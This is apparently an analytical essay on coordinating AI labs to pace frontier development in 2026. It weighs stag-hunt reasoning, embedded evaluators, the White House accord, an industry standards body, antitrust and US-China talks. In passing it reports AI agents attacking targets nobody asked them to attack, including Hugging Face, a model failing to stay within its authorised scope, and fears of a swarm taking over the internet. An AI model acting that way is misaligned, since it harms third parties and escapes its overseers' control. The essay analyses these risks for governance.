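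These commitments are close to the best responses in a stag hunt, since Anthropic would pace its development if every serious rival did and keep going if one didn't. The promise to slow down while ahead resembles the leader's choice in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, where a leader can pause at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. The policy is therefore consistent with a conditional preference for restraint, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same promises if it expected the conditions never to hold. Anthropic's behavior would show which is true only if all its competitors had strong protections and it had to delay a profitable model to match them.

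Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do. Restraint is fragile when companies hold back only if they expect others to do the same, because a change in expectations is enough to end it. Each company's retreat also gives its rivals a reason to expect less restraint from others. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who now think laboratories' safety commitments are worthless, and summarises one reaction as "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

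From 2023 to 2026, an observer could have inferred from the same record either that companies keep their safety promises or that they keep them only until doing so becomes expensive, so past compliance could not have settled what to expect. The economist Robert Sugden argues that people who learn from experience must already agree on which patterns to project into the future, and here they had no shared basis for choosing.

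Critics and defenders of the change also disagree about what kind of norm Anthropic had adopted. "Others aren't doing it" is a reasonable excuse under a social norm, but not to someone who thinks a company has a moral duty not to endanger the public. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, participants disagree about whether earlier arguments for such commitments had implied a unilateral pause. One points to their "escape clauses", while another finds it odd to read an unstated condition about rivals' behavior into a promise to delay.

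Version 3.0 is clearer about its conditions, but they are hard to satisfy. If Anthropic had four competitors at the relevant level and each had an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would do so. And if every company adopted the same policy, each could end up waiting for the others' evidence.

Anthropic hopes that developers will break this circle by investing in demonstrations of safety that others can check. Outside evaluators could help provide these demonstrations. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made matched pledges to admit such evaluators, which may do more for restraint than another promise to pause.

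## Who could act as the authority: a company, a government, an industry body or a treaty partner

By December 2026, employees, chief executives, governments, a planned industry body and a king had all tried to tell AI developers how to behave. In a stag hunt, such a speaker would not need the power to punish, but would have to name an action definite enough for everyone to recognise. All the relevant developers must hear the recommendation, with no rival speaker urging them to do something else. Each developer must gain by following it if the others do (the obedience condition), and be able to see whether they have.

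### Employees and chief executives

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

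The signatories did not ask any developer to slow down, so no company could comply or refuse. The statement was more useful for showing people at rival companies that they shared a worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That can help if executives are hiding a shared wish to slow down. But a scientist's signature does not reliably predict what a company will do. Meta's chief scientist signed in July, but ETV Bharat reported that in September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

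In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (12 September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that even an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, because today's models are capable enough to be worth studying.

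Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

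Sam Altman replied within hours that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents.

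OpenAI copied the part of the plan that was easiest to check, which was having outside evaluators in the company's offices. Pacing was harder to check because Amodei gave no figure for how fast a properly paced company would move, so rivals could endorse it without changing anything.

### What changed after the essay

Amodei (2026) wrote at the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This shortens the monitoring lag only if rivals learn what the evaluators find. An evaluator who reports safety incidents doesn't necessarily tell OpenAI that Anthropic has started a larger training run, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep that secret. If the two companies first agreed on a limit, the same evaluators could work in both and confirm every month that each was within it.

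Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The launches are weak evidence of bad faith, since the companies had presumably done most of the work earlier and Amodei had not asked anyone to stop releasing models. But they suggest that companies could support a slower pace without taking on any visible obligation.

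The companies also held back some of their work. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that leaders of both companies cited their own pauses when they called for tighter rules on 30 November.

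These pauses are better evidence of restraint than any of the statements, because delay is expensive. But each company seems to have paused because of worries about its own models, not because a rival had held back, so the pauses are weak evidence of whether the companies can coordinate. Anthropic could perhaps have used its six-week delay to test its rivals' intentions without giving up much, like the brief slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's example. But a rival can only join a slowdown it knows about, and this one apparently became public only in late November.

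### Three proposals on one day

On 30 November, three leading developers called for different limits on AI. Amodei suggested a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

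Amodei's waiting period would be the easiest to verify, because an embedded evaluator could see when a new model starts doing research and count the days. It would slow development most when research is fastest. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with the help of the last, a 60-day wait reduces the number of generations from about three a year to two. If it takes 30 days, the same wait reduces the number from twelve to four. However fast research became, the wait would limit a company to about six generations a year.

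The rule would still need to define "new model", since a company could keep improving an old one in small steps, and to give a single number instead of a range. The limit that OpenAI's founders want is harder to apply because developers would have to measure how far a system's intelligence exceeds people's, and a model can be far better than people at mathematics but worse at running a business.

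Even developers that sincerely want a limit could spend months disagreeing about which one to adopt. None of them is well placed to choose it for the others, because each gains if its rivals slow down. Amodei doesn't claim that role for Anthropic, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

Amodei thinks a leading company can improve the others by example, which he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks its recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that help with hiring. Slowing down is a much bigger sacrifice, and a company has to stay near the front to set the most powerful example. thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals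 to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can still set an example to some extent from behind. The case for staying in front therefore depends on how much weaker the example would be from second place.

### The American government

The US government can reach American developers more directly than any other candidate can. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer showed that the government can switch off the most powerful models overnight.

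On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirement, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, partly to make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports.

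Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

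The requests are better designed for coordination than the chief executives' essays. The companies heard them together, the tasks have deadlines, and outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor. The tasks are also a small burden compared with the value of the President's goodwill. But a company could meet every deadline while developing AI as fast as it can.

The audits might later support a limit on speed, if rivals believed them. The accord provides neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Suppose a strict auditor passes 90% of companies that will keep to the limit and 20% of those that won't, while a lenient one passes 95% and 80%. A developer that starts out 50% sure its rival will keep to the limit becomes 82% sure after a pass from the strict auditor, but only 54% sure after a pass from the lenient one.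 If it thinks its rival is equally likely to have hired either kind, a pass makes it 65% sure, just short of the two thirds it needs in the stag hunt where *T* is 3.

The President is the strongest opponent of pacing. CBS News reported that three days before the signing he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the day's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

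A public statement can lead developers to coordinate on racing as easily as on pacing. A developer that had been 70% sure its rival would hold back would know that the rival had also heard the President, and it would race if its confidence fell to 66%. Congress could name a different course, but it had passed no new law in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### The European Union's power to fine

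The European Union can already punish AI developers, including American and Chinese companies that sell there. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

A fine of that size is small compared with the rewards of winning. If a year's turnover is roughly equated with the prize of 100 in Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race, the fine is 3. At a maximum risk of 60%, a fine of 3 that was sure to be imposed for playing Unsafe would lower how confident a player must be that its rival will play Safe, before doing so itself, from 68% to 58%.

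Europe can penalise companies under the Act, but the Act doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A company can race while assessing and reducing systemic risks as the Act requires. The Act also gives regulators more power over models that companies sell in Europe than over systems they keep for their own research elsewhere.

### A standards body run by the companies

In July, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would have served as a joint authority for the industry and the government. The government would back it, the laboratories would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Companies would submit their models voluntarily at first, but passing the body's tests could later become a condition of selling in the United States. TechCentral reports that the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within a day. Amodei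 agreed with the direction but preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Two months later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a draft executive order for the federal part of the plan had by then failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it does not appear to have opened by early December.

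An industry body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Strict certification could solve the problem of lenient auditors. A company that had promised to pace its development could then prove to the others that it was keeping its promise.

Nobody has set out what the body could do to a member that ignored it. The body is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's authority comes largely from the law, which requires most firms that deal with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. A developer that left a purely voluntary body would lose only the body's approval, unless customers, insurers or governments required that approval. Hassabis hopes that companies will want the prestige of having models important enough to test. Prestige may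 be enough to persuade a company to have a model tested, but it is a weak reason to delay releasing one that would put the company ahead of its competitors.

The body might also fail to cover every important developer. Hassabis wants the same tests for frontier models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to comply. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from giving many people access to the technology, so he may reject the tests on principle as well as for commercial reasons.

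### Antitrust and the protection of incumbents

Competitors that agree on how fast to work also face a legal problem. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to delay better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill to create a narrow exemption for AI laboratories that share information about threats. As described there, the bill would let one company warn another about a dangerous model but would not let them agree to stop training it.

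In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. There is good reason for suspicion, because executives who may lawfully discuss release dates could also discuss prices, or agree to hold back something harmless that customers want.

A public authority could reduce the need for an antitrust exemption, because companies that each follow a limit it names don't have to bargain with one another. The authority would have to choose the limit independently, since a court might still ask whether the companies had used it to disguise a private deal. The planned Standards Authority has a drawback here, because the companies are designing it.

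David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's plan for a different reason. He calls it "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend half.

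One reply is that small models carry their own risks, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Those risks are a reason for some rules on small models, but a limit on the speed of frontier development could still exempt models far behind the frontier, because they don't set the pace. Hassabis's proposal already exempts start-ups and academic systems.

Companies just behind the leaders have a stronger objection, because an exemption for small firms wouldn't help them. Alberto writes that the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in third or fourth place may see that as the freeze a leader prefers. Zuckerberg's dissent fits this explanation but Musk's support doesn't, so commercial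 position can't account for every reaction.

A limit can both benefit the leaders and reduce the danger, so the fact that they benefit doesn't refute the case for it. But it does make them poor advocates for the limit, because laggards have less reason to trust terms that the leaders wrote.

### The United States and China

Only the United States and China together can give orders to most of the developers near the frontier. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue between the two governments, according to Axios. The US government called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and, by the American account, agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions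 made by AI. In the results they announced, neither government committed to slowing down AI development.

A prompt call over the channel about a runaway system might still keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and a direct conversation creates common knowledge between the two sides. But a state that fears being overtaken needs to know whether its rival has started a larger training run, and it won't learn that from a report of an accident.

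Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Alberto quotes a passage from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers.

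Whether export controls help depends on what China would get by complying. In the earlier example, where an agreement is worth 3 to the laggard and racing is worth 2, the laggard needs to be 67% sure that the leader will comply. If the controls reduce the value of racing to 1.5 and the agreement is still worth 3, the laggard needs to be only 50% sure. But if they also reduce the value of the agreement to 2.25, the required confidence returns to 67%. Controls that stay in place whatever China does may therefore make China weaker without making it more willing to pace.

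The United States could instead offer to relax some controls once it had verified that China was complying. Amodei worries that a slowdown might let China overtake. Extra chips would increase that danger if the agreement later failed. A cautious version of the offer would release chips in small amounts and stop as soon as inspectors lost access, which would require far more monitoring than the incident channel provides.

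### Paris, Dumfries House and the G20

Several countries outside the two leading powers have tried to organise an agreement. In November, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway joined ten AI companies in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of problems and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. It was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

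A promise to shut down a malfunctioning system is more definite than a promise to be careful, but it applies only after something has gone wrong and doesn't limit how fast a company builds the next system. Even if these signatories agreed to a pacing rule, each would still worry that Google, Meta or a Chinese developer might carry on alone.

On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence at Buckingham Palace. He had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts international discussions, then ran confidential talks on the wording. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the text.

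In some ways the King resembles the bystander directing traffic in McAdams's example, since he has no power over the companies and does not compete with them. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI attributes the King's success in convening them partly to the palace's prestige and partly to British independence from the two leading powers. That prestige has limits, since The National reports that Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to the September meeting but a regional policy leader to the palace, and it names no Chinese developer among the guests.

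A bystander directing traffic points at a particular car, but the ten Machina Carta principles are less specific. The one closest to addressing the pace of AI development is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", which no developer could use to tell whether a rival had moved too fast. The guidance beneath the principles is sometimes more definite. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the example that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education and security. But nobody checks whether companies comply, and there are no penalties.

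IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) describes the organisers' aim as framing human values and limits against which people can judge their choices. The organisers did not set out to regulate. Thesis9 suggests that campaigners and regulators could later quote the principles to a company that ignored them. Norms can develop this way, but the companies may have come to the palace partly because the principles required so little of them. Their attendance is therefore weak evidence that they would return to accept a limit on training.

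British officials have so far relied on persuasion. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years and could credibly name a technical limit. But in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says that it is not seeking to mandate requirements and wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards.

Burnham hopes to reach a global agreement on human control of AI through the G20, which includes the United States and China. He planned to outline his ideas at its meeting in Florida in December 2026, and he wants leaders to ratify the agreement in Manchester in November 2027. According to Thesis9, he has warned that waiting for the Manchester summit would be too slow.
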